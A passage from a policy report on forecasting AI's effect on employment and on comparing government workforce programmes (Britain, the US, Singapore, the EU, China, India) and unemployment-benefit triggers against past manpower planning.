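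For quarterly figures, the moving average was more accurate than every model. Its mean squared error, which penalises large misses heavily, was 526, compared with 1,206 for the best model. For yearly figures, the best model was more accurate, with an error of 656 compared with 1,525 for the moving average. However, an average of the last three years was an easy benchmark to beat because those years included the hiring boom after the pandemic.

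Some of the models' answers were absurdly large, especially when Osborn and colleagues asked for growth rates instead of levels. The models also did well on a separate set of figures for AI-related jobs, but their training data covered some of those years, so they may have memorized the answers. All three models date from 2024 and are far weaker than today's. The test is therefore poor evidence of what AI can forecast now, though it does give governments good reason to compare any AI forecast with one from a simple rule.

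Lee (2026), in *Position*, argues that machine-learning researchers should treat forecasting AI's effect on work as a central problem. Lee wants forecasts to give a range or a probability, and wants researchers to score them repeatedly as results come in. The forecasts should be calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

One way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives a 90% chance that an occupation will shrink, the score is 0.01 if it shrinks and 0.81 if it doesn't. A forecaster who claimed to be 90% sure each time but was right 52% of the time, BLS's old record for picking faster-growing occupations, would average 0.39, much worse than the 0.25 they would get by always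 saying 50%.

Lee also proposes contests in which teams forecast the same outcomes from the same data, with labour-market specialists choosing the questions. Lee argues that better forecasts would help the market work because firms and workers already act on their expectations about AI. This is a reply to economists who say that markets will adjust without forecasts. Reliable forecast ranges would also help colleges, which could train enough people for the low end and wait for more evidence before adding places.

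### Harder to forecast, quicker to check

According to Lee, AI makes forecasting harder because its abilities change quickly, employers adopt it at different speeds, and they redesign jobs around it. Employers also adopt AI partly because workers are scarce or expensive, so a forecaster can't treat adoption as independent of the labour market. A relationship between exposure to AI and employment that held in 2025 may not hold in 2030.

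But forecasters now have much faster data. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* tracks ADP employment by age and exposure, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues plan to update its main results every month. Evaluators of the American forecast for 1960–75 had to wait fifteen years to compare it with the outcome. Evaluators can score a forecast of next year's hiring of young programmers within months of the year's end. After a few rounds, a government would know which forecasters to trust for forecasts one year ahead.

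That record would be weak evidence of their accuracy over ten years. The value of faster data therefore depends on how long training takes. Students who began a four-year degree in autumn 2022 had finished three years of it by August 2025, when the payroll study first appeared. Monthly data came too late to change their choice of degree, but could still help them choose their final courses or look for work in a less exposed occupation.

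## Current government strategies for AI and work, tested against the record

In 2025 and 2026, governments announced free AI courses, research institutes and new school lessons, although economists still disagreed about how AI was affecting jobs. Few of these programmes are old enough to have measurable results, but their designs can be compared with those of earlier plans.

### Six questions for a workforce plan

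1. Does the plan depend on a single forecast? American forecasts for detailed occupations were off by about 21% on average, often more than the shortage planners hoped to fill.
2. Can the government revise the plan faster than people can train? Singapore limited its medical places in 1993 and took more than a decade to correct the mistake.
3. Is the training broad enough to be useful if the forecast is wrong? Of the Estonians who had jobs in both 1989 and 1995, 47% had changed their detailed occupation.
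4. Does anyone compare the results with similar people who did not take part? Many people who lose a job find another without taking a course.
5. What do workers get if the forecast is wrong? A trainee who finds no work in the new occupation still needs an income, and perhaps a second course.
6. Who bears the cost of the error? After the computer science boom, colleges had staff they didn't need and some graduates had large debts and no job in the field.

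Getting training plans right matters more the longer the training takes. A useless twenty-minute course wastes little time, but a wrong forecast of how many doctors are needed can affect hospitals for decades.

### Britain's target of 10 million workers

In January 2026 the British government raised its target for AI training by 2030 from 7.5 million workers to 10 million, or about three in ten people in work, according to its *AI Skills Boost explainer* (2026). OECD's *UK AI Skills Hub* (2026) adds that 2 million of them should come from small and medium-sized firms, and that 23 technology companies are partners in the scheme. Any adult can take the courses online for free.

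The UK government's *AI Skills Boost* reports that people had completed 1,001,147 courses by January 2026. The count began in June 2025, so people completed about 143,000 courses a month. At that pace, the total would reach roughly 9.5 million by the end of 2030. But the target is measured in workers, and some people take more than one course. If the average learner takes two, the same pace would train fewer than 5 million people.

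Completing a course can also mean little. Computer Weekly's *UK government signs more partners to boost AI skills across the country* reports that, according to the government, people can finish the courses in under 20 minutes. The beginner courses that FE Week lists range from using Google's AI in its office software to the mathematics of machine learning. Learners earn a virtual badge if their course covers six basic skills. According to the UK government's *AI foundation skills for work benchmark*, these include analysing information with AI tools and understanding the risks of using them.

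Such general training doesn't depend on a forecast of occupations, and a worker loses little if it proves useless. But it won't do much for someone whose occupation is disappearing. A claims clerk who learns to check an AI tool's output may do the job better and still lose it. The government also can't tell from a count of completed courses whether anyone kept a job or earned more. It could find out cheaply by inviting a random half of the staff at some large employers this year and the rest next year, then comparing the two groups' pay and employment in tax records.

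The UK government has given £27 million of its £187 million TechFirst programme to a scheme to help employers fill or create up to 1,000 technology jobs. That is £27,000 per job if the scheme reaches its maximum, although the money also pays for courses and traineeships. Some employers would have filled these jobs anyway, so the government will need a comparison group here too.

In August 2026 an MP asked what the government was doing about the risk of AI displacing workers. A minister replied in September (UK Parliament, *Employment*, 2026), listing the free courses, AI training for over 400,000 young people, apprenticeships, work placements and a new research body, the AI Economics Institute. The minister mentioned no new income support for people who lose their jobs.

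The institute belongs jointly to the Treasury and the science department, and the economist Simon Johnson chairs it, as MIT Stone Center's *Simon Johnson named chair of UK’s AI Economics Institute* reports. Its prospectus, the UK government's *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026), acknowledges that exposure estimates need evidence of how firms actually use AI, and that models of AI's effects rely on untested assumptions. These include elasticities of substitution, which the manpower planners of the 1960s assumed to be zero.

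The AI Economics Institute plans to monitor the economy and build scenarios, but it can't set policy. Its prospectus doesn't specify a level of job losses at which a department would have to act. Earlier, in January 2026, ministers announced a unit to advise on when new policies were needed, according to IFOW's *DSIT Announcement* (2026). Such advice is useful only if someone has the money and authority to follow it. Ireland's government had both, and it paid for the courses its skills experts recommended.

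### American federal policy and RAISE US

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the Labor Department to set up an AI Workforce Research Hub to study AI's effects on jobs repeatedly and plan for a range of outcomes. It also told officials to identify high-priority occupations for building AI infrastructure, such as electricians and technicians who install cooling systems.

The research therefore doesn't depend on one forecast. The training partly does, because an apprentice electrician who starts now will qualify around 2030, when the boom in data centres may be over. The risk is tolerable because electricians can also work on houses and power lines. Someone trained only to install one company's cooling equipment would face a greater risk.

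In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to plan for more than 1 million new apprentices a year. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) finds support for apprenticeships in both parties. But employers decide how many apprentices to hire, and in Ireland employers hired less than a fifth as many in 2010 as in 2006.

Congress has also extended Pell grants, the main federal grants for low-income students, to courses of 8 to 15 weeks. The change was part of a budget law of July 2025 and took effect in July 2026. State governors decide which courses prepare people for occupations in demand, and they can change their lists much faster than a university can change a degree. For a course to qualify, at least 70% of students must finish, and at least 70% of those who finish must find work. The job placement rule is a weak test, because 70% of participants in the main federal training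 programmes had jobs six months after leaving, so a course could pass without having helped anyone.

The largest new private effort is RAISE US, a nonprofit that former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo and former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb launched in June 2026. It started with more than $500 million and partnerships with Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026). By late October, companies and foundations had committed over $735 million towards a goal of $1 billion, according to *RAISE US, new group to help steer AI-era workforce* (Allen, 2026).

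Even $735 million would train only about 57,000 people at $13,000 each, the average cost in the American trials, or 26,000 people at Year Up's cost per person. Boak cites a Boston Consulting Group estimate that AI could eliminate as many as 25 million American jobs in five years, in which case RAISE US would have about $29 for each lost job.

The money makes more sense as a budget for experiments. Raimondo expects little bold action from Congress in the next few years, and wants states to test ideas that Congress can adopt later. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026) says the group will try new incentives for companies to retrain their staff, support for people between jobs, and training tied to what employers need. The group will judge success by "whether workers land and keep good jobs".

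That is a better measure than completed courses, but it also needs a comparison group. RAISE US should be able to arrange one, because its advisers include Raj Chetty, whose team has already used tax records to evaluate training programmes. It should also publish the results of failed pilots, since backers such as Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation have an interest in showing that workers can adapt to AI.

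### Singapore, the EU, China and India

Singapore now gives mid-career workers enough money to take time off work to study. Since May 2024, citizens aged 40 and over have had S$4,000 for approved courses on top of the original S$500 credit. Those who study full-time can get up to S$3,000 a month for up to two years. Since April 2025, people on low and middle incomes who lose their jobs can also get up to S$6,000 over six months while they look for work. These payments help workers even if the government's forecast is wrong. But Singapore still makes forecasts, and its 2023 AI strategy aimed to triple the number of AI practitioners to 15,000.

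The European Union set a much larger target in its Digital Decade programme, which calls for 20 million information and communications technology (ICT) specialists by 2030. It had about 10 million in 2024, so the number would have to grow by about 12% a year. The European Commission proposed the target in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and no university has to fill a quota to meet it. The EU's globalisation adjustment fund helps governments pay for retraining after large layoffs. Since 2021, workers have not needed to show whether trade, automation or something else cost them their jobs, a question that delayed many American claims for trade assistance.

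China's labour ministry plans to subsidise more than 30 million courses of vocational training between 2025 and 2027. Like the British figure, this counts courses taken, so one worker can be counted several times.

India, a lower-middle-income country, approved about 10,372 crore rupees (roughly $1.2 billion) for its IndiaAI Mission in 2024, much of it for computing power. The mission also planned to support 500 doctoral students, 5,000 master's students and 8,000 undergraduates in AI. In November 2025 the government added a free four-and-a-half-hour course, aiming to reach 10 million people, the same target as Britain, which has about a twentieth of India's population.

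The table applies the six questions to four of these programmes.

| | Britain's free AI courses | RAISE US | Short courses with Pell grants | EU target for ICT specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on a single forecast? | No | No | Partly, through lists of occupations in demand | The target is one number for 2030 |
| Faster to revise than the training? | Can change at any time, but so can AI tools | Pilots can change as results come in | Depends on how often governors update the lists | No, it dates from 2021 |
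| Broad enough to survive an error? | General but basic | Depends on the pilot | Usually trains for one occupation | One field, with many kinds of job |
| Comparison group? | No, counts courses | None announced at launch | No, uses placement rates | No, counts specialists |
| Help if the forecast is wrong? | None from the programme | Plans to test support between jobs | Ordinary benefits only | Depends on the country |
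| Who bears the cost? | Taxpayers and partner firms | Donors and trainees | Taxpayers and trainees | Mainly students and universities |

Britain's courses do well against the record mainly because so little depends on them. The European target does worst, although a government could ignore it without doing any harm.

### School lessons and degree courses

AI lessons in schools take the longest to affect the workforce. Since September 2025, Beijing has required at least eight hours of AI lessons a year from primary school onwards. A child who was six when the requirement began will turn 18 in 2037. England plans to introduce a revised curriculum in September 2028, and an 11-year-old who starts secondary school then will finish in 2035. India planned to teach AI from about age eight, starting in the 2026–27 school year. In the United States, President Trump signed an order in April 2025 that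 created a task force on AI education and a national competition for pupils.

Nobody can know which AI tools these children will use at work. Lessons in statistics, in how AI systems make mistakes and in how to check an answer are likely to stay useful longer than lessons in writing instructions for a particular chatbot. Eight hours a year also takes little time from other subjects, so little is lost if the lessons prove less useful than expected.

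A specialised degree is riskier. In 2019 China allowed the first 35 universities to offer undergraduate degrees in AI, and by 2024 more than 500 offered one. The first students graduated in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out, with degrees designed before most people had used a large language model. A degree with plenty of mathematics and general computing should stay useful through such changes better than one built around the methods of 2019. Connecticut, which is paying for AI engineering degrees at its public university, faces the same choice.

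Closing courses can be as risky as opening them. In 2023 China's education ministry and other departments told universities to adjust about 20% of their courses by 2025, adding some to suit new industries and removing others the economy no longer needed. In the 2024 round, by the ministry's count, universities opened about 1,800 courses, suspended admissions to 2,200 and abolished 1,400. When the evidence is weak, suspending admissions is safer than abolishing a course, because the university can reopen it if demand recovers, which is hard to do once the teachers have left.

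The United States relies more on graduates' pay. Under the 2025 budget law, a degree course can lose access to federal loans if, in two years out of three, its graduates typically earn less than people who never went to college. This rule needs no forecast, and it should stop some students from borrowing for courses that lead to low pay. But it uses earnings four years after graduation, so for a four-year degree it measures the pay of people who enrolled about eight years earlier. It may take almost as long to detect that AI has made a degree less valuable.

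Colleges that cut courses because of AI exposure scores have even less evidence to support their decisions. The scores can't show whether employers will want fewer translators or pay less for each translation. Students were also already leaving computer science without government direction.

### Plans that still set numbers for occupations

Few governments now calculate every training place from an output target, as the Mediterranean planners did, but some still set a target number of specialists to reach by a given date. Singapore is aiming for 15,000 AI practitioners, the EU for 20 million ICT specialists and, on a smaller scale, India for 500 doctoral students. Britain's clean-energy plan, with its 860,000 jobs and 31 priority occupations, is closer to the old method because the government is building training policy around a forecast of demand.

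Economists' models can encourage the same approach. Victoria University's *These jobs will thrive* simulates an Australian economy in which AI speeds up growth and the country needs more buildings. Carpenters, bricklayers, construction labourers and cleaners are among the occupations that grow most in the simulation. The paper's first recommendation is that governments prepare people for the occupations that will grow strongly.

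If AI raised growth less than the model assumes, or if building sites got good robots, Australia would have trained too many bricklayers. A government could still use the simulation to look for trades that are already short of workers, then expand training in them gradually.

Brookings also wants to steer millions of people towards named occupations, mainly skilled nursing and the building trades. Its case is stronger because it starts from chronic shortages that employers already report and warns that no career is "future-proof". But training a registered nurse takes two to four years, so planners would still need to consider demand in 2030. They would also need to check, as Australia's skills agency does, whether posts are vacant because too few people are trained or because pay and conditions are poor.

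### Rival proposals for the next step

Policy researchers disagree about how much governments should try to look ahead. Furman (2024), a former chief economic adviser to President Obama, argues that governments should base policy on work as it is now and has been in the recent past. In his view, the United States already has a flexible labour market but does too little to prepare people for jobs and connect them with employers, a problem it could fix without knowing what AI will do.

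The Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, prefers to prepare for several futures. In *AI is coming. Prepare for the worst*, Wiltshire and Chang consider mass unemployment unlikely but possible, and want officials to plan for it now. They suggest unemployment insurance linked to previous pay, early access to pension savings, intensive retraining courses, and learning accounts that workers could use throughout their careers.

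Planning for several scenarios is a sensible response to forecasts that contradict one another. British officials have published a set in GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, and warn that they "are not predictions". Partnership on AI's *Steering AI’s Economic Impacts Before They Arrive* (2026) describes how unions, companies and campaign groups in Washington in July 2026 worked through a slow and a fast scenario for 2030, then asked what they would need to start in 2026 under either one.

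Working backwards from both scenarios makes the exercise useful because it identifies the training that employers will need in either one. Scenarios help much less if each department picks the one that suits its existing plan. Grattan's own proposals also rely on a forecast, since they would retrain people for sectors such as health care and clean energy on the expectation that these will keep growing. Learning accounts would need much better safeguards than the English and Dutch schemes had.

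Australia has begun to collect some of the evidence such plans would need. *AI and employment in Australia* (2026), by the country's employment department (DEWR), finds that jobs for young people and graduates have held up so far, although conditions have softened in some occupations highly exposed to AI.

Brookings published two frameworks in 2026 that give different advice. *Getting to all-of-the-above* recommends using four kinds of policy at once. "Brakes" slow the automation of jobs, "steers" influence what workers and employers choose, and "buffers" support people who lose out. "Shifts" are larger changes, such as a shorter working week or public ownership of part of the wealth AI creates. *Workforce policy for the age of AI* argues that AI's effects will be uneven and that governments should use targeted, adaptive policies instead of sweeping ones.

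The evidence so far favours the targeted approach, because the clearest effects are on young workers in a limited number of occupations. But the broader framework has an advantage if AI improves quickly. Some American states have already introduced brakes on AI, such as an Illinois law against using it in place of mental health professionals. A brake can help even if forecasts of jobs are inaccurate. If it delays displacement by three years, a worker has time to complete a three-year course. The drawback is that patients or customers may wait longer for a better or cheaper service, as patients would have if a law had kept AI out of the Swedish breast screening trial.

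In its five policy planks, Equitable Growth puts more weight on acting before anyone knows how large the disruption will be. That is reasonable for policies such as faster benefits and early advice, which are useful whether a worker lost a job to AI, a foreign competitor or a recession. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* makes a similar case for strengthening support after a job loss "for any reason".

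Proposals also differ on who should provide that support. Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* proposes new insurance against disruption from AI. Hertel-Fernandez's *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (2026) would have unions run jobless benefits and retraining, partly to help them recruit members. Sweden's job security councils show that unions can do such work well alongside employers. But just under 6% of American private-sector workers belong to a union, and Brookings researchers found that the workers most exposed to AI are the least likely to belong. American unions would have to build much of the system from scratch.

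### Whether adaptive policy would be too slow

All these proposals assume that governments will have time to watch what happens and respond. The neuroscientist Vivienne Ming told Boak that AI was disrupting several sectors at once, "faster than any institution can respond". If companies laid off millions of office workers within a year, even a good six-month course would come too late for many of them. Colleges would first need to find teachers and money, and perhaps nobody would know which employers would be hiring when the course ended.

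Governments can pay people much faster than they can retrain them. They could write a law in advance that extends unemployment benefits automatically when unemployment reaches a certain level or rises by a certain amount. Officials would not have to forecast employment by occupation or prove that AI had caused each job loss.

Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework (2026) proposes a system of this kind, with unemployment as the main trigger. At around 5% unemployment, it recommends preparations such as wage insurance, sectoral training and investment accounts for every American. At around 10%, it would extend benefits and make monthly payments to people who had used them up. Anthropic would also support rules on how quickly firms could displace workers, provided the rules applied to every firm. The company sells the technology that may cause the displacement, so it has an interest in which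 remedies governments choose. Its case for automatic benefits is still sound, and it admits that retraining and job-search help may not be enough if AI can replace most human work.

The United States has had a programme for automatically extending unemployment benefits since 1970, but it often starts late. Under one version, which states can choose to adopt, the extension begins only when the unemployment rate averages at least 6.5% over three months and is at least 10% higher than in the same months of either of the previous two years. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed a faster signal, which is triggered when the three-month average rises half a percentage point above its lowest level in the previous year.

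Suppose unemployment is steady at 4.0% until January, then rises by 0.3 points every month. Sahm's signal responds to the April figures, when the three-month average reaches 4.6%, but the existing trigger doesn't respond until the November figures, when the average reaches 6.7%. Someone laid off at the start of February with 26 weeks of benefits would use them up in August and could wait at least three months for more.

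The present American rule has another weakness if jobs disappear permanently. Suppose unemployment rises from 4% to 8% and stays there. After two years, the rate is no longer higher than in either of the previous two years, so the extended benefits stop even though unemployment is still 8%. The rule suits recessions because employers start hiring again afterwards. A law meant for AI would also need to continue support while unemployment remained high.

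National unemployment is also a poor signal of harm to a small group. In a labour force of about 170 million, another 850,000 people would have to be unemployed to raise the rate by half a point. Hiring of young programmers could fall sharply without setting off any trigger. Many of those affected would be new graduates, who usually can't claim unemployment insurance because they haven't worked enough, or people who had taken lower-paid jobs and so wouldn't count as unemployed. Anthropic therefore recommends watching wages and underemployment too, and would pay new jobseekers who can't find work after a documented search.

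GovAI's *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* suggests studying a programme of adjustment assistance that would grow with AI's effects on the labour market. Such a programme could direct extra help to occupations based on their current claims and vacancies. It would target particular occupations, as manpower planners did, but only after workers had begun to lose their jobs.

Automatic payments also depend on offices that can deliver them. During the pandemic, many American states took months to set up emergency benefits because their computer systems were so old, and they wrongly paid out billions of dollars. Poorer countries have a bigger problem. Anthropic notes that only 52% of the world's people have any social protection. India's government could not simply extend unemployment benefits, because most people there work informally and most workers don't have them.

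Extending unemployment benefits would give people more time to find work but wouldn't create jobs. Thirteen more weeks at $400 a week would cost $5,200 per person, or $5.2 billion for every million people, which is about seven times what RAISE US has raised. Monroe (2026), in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, argues that sweeping displacement would require other policies as well. Wage insurance is one candidate, but Anthropic points out that studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging than the American one.
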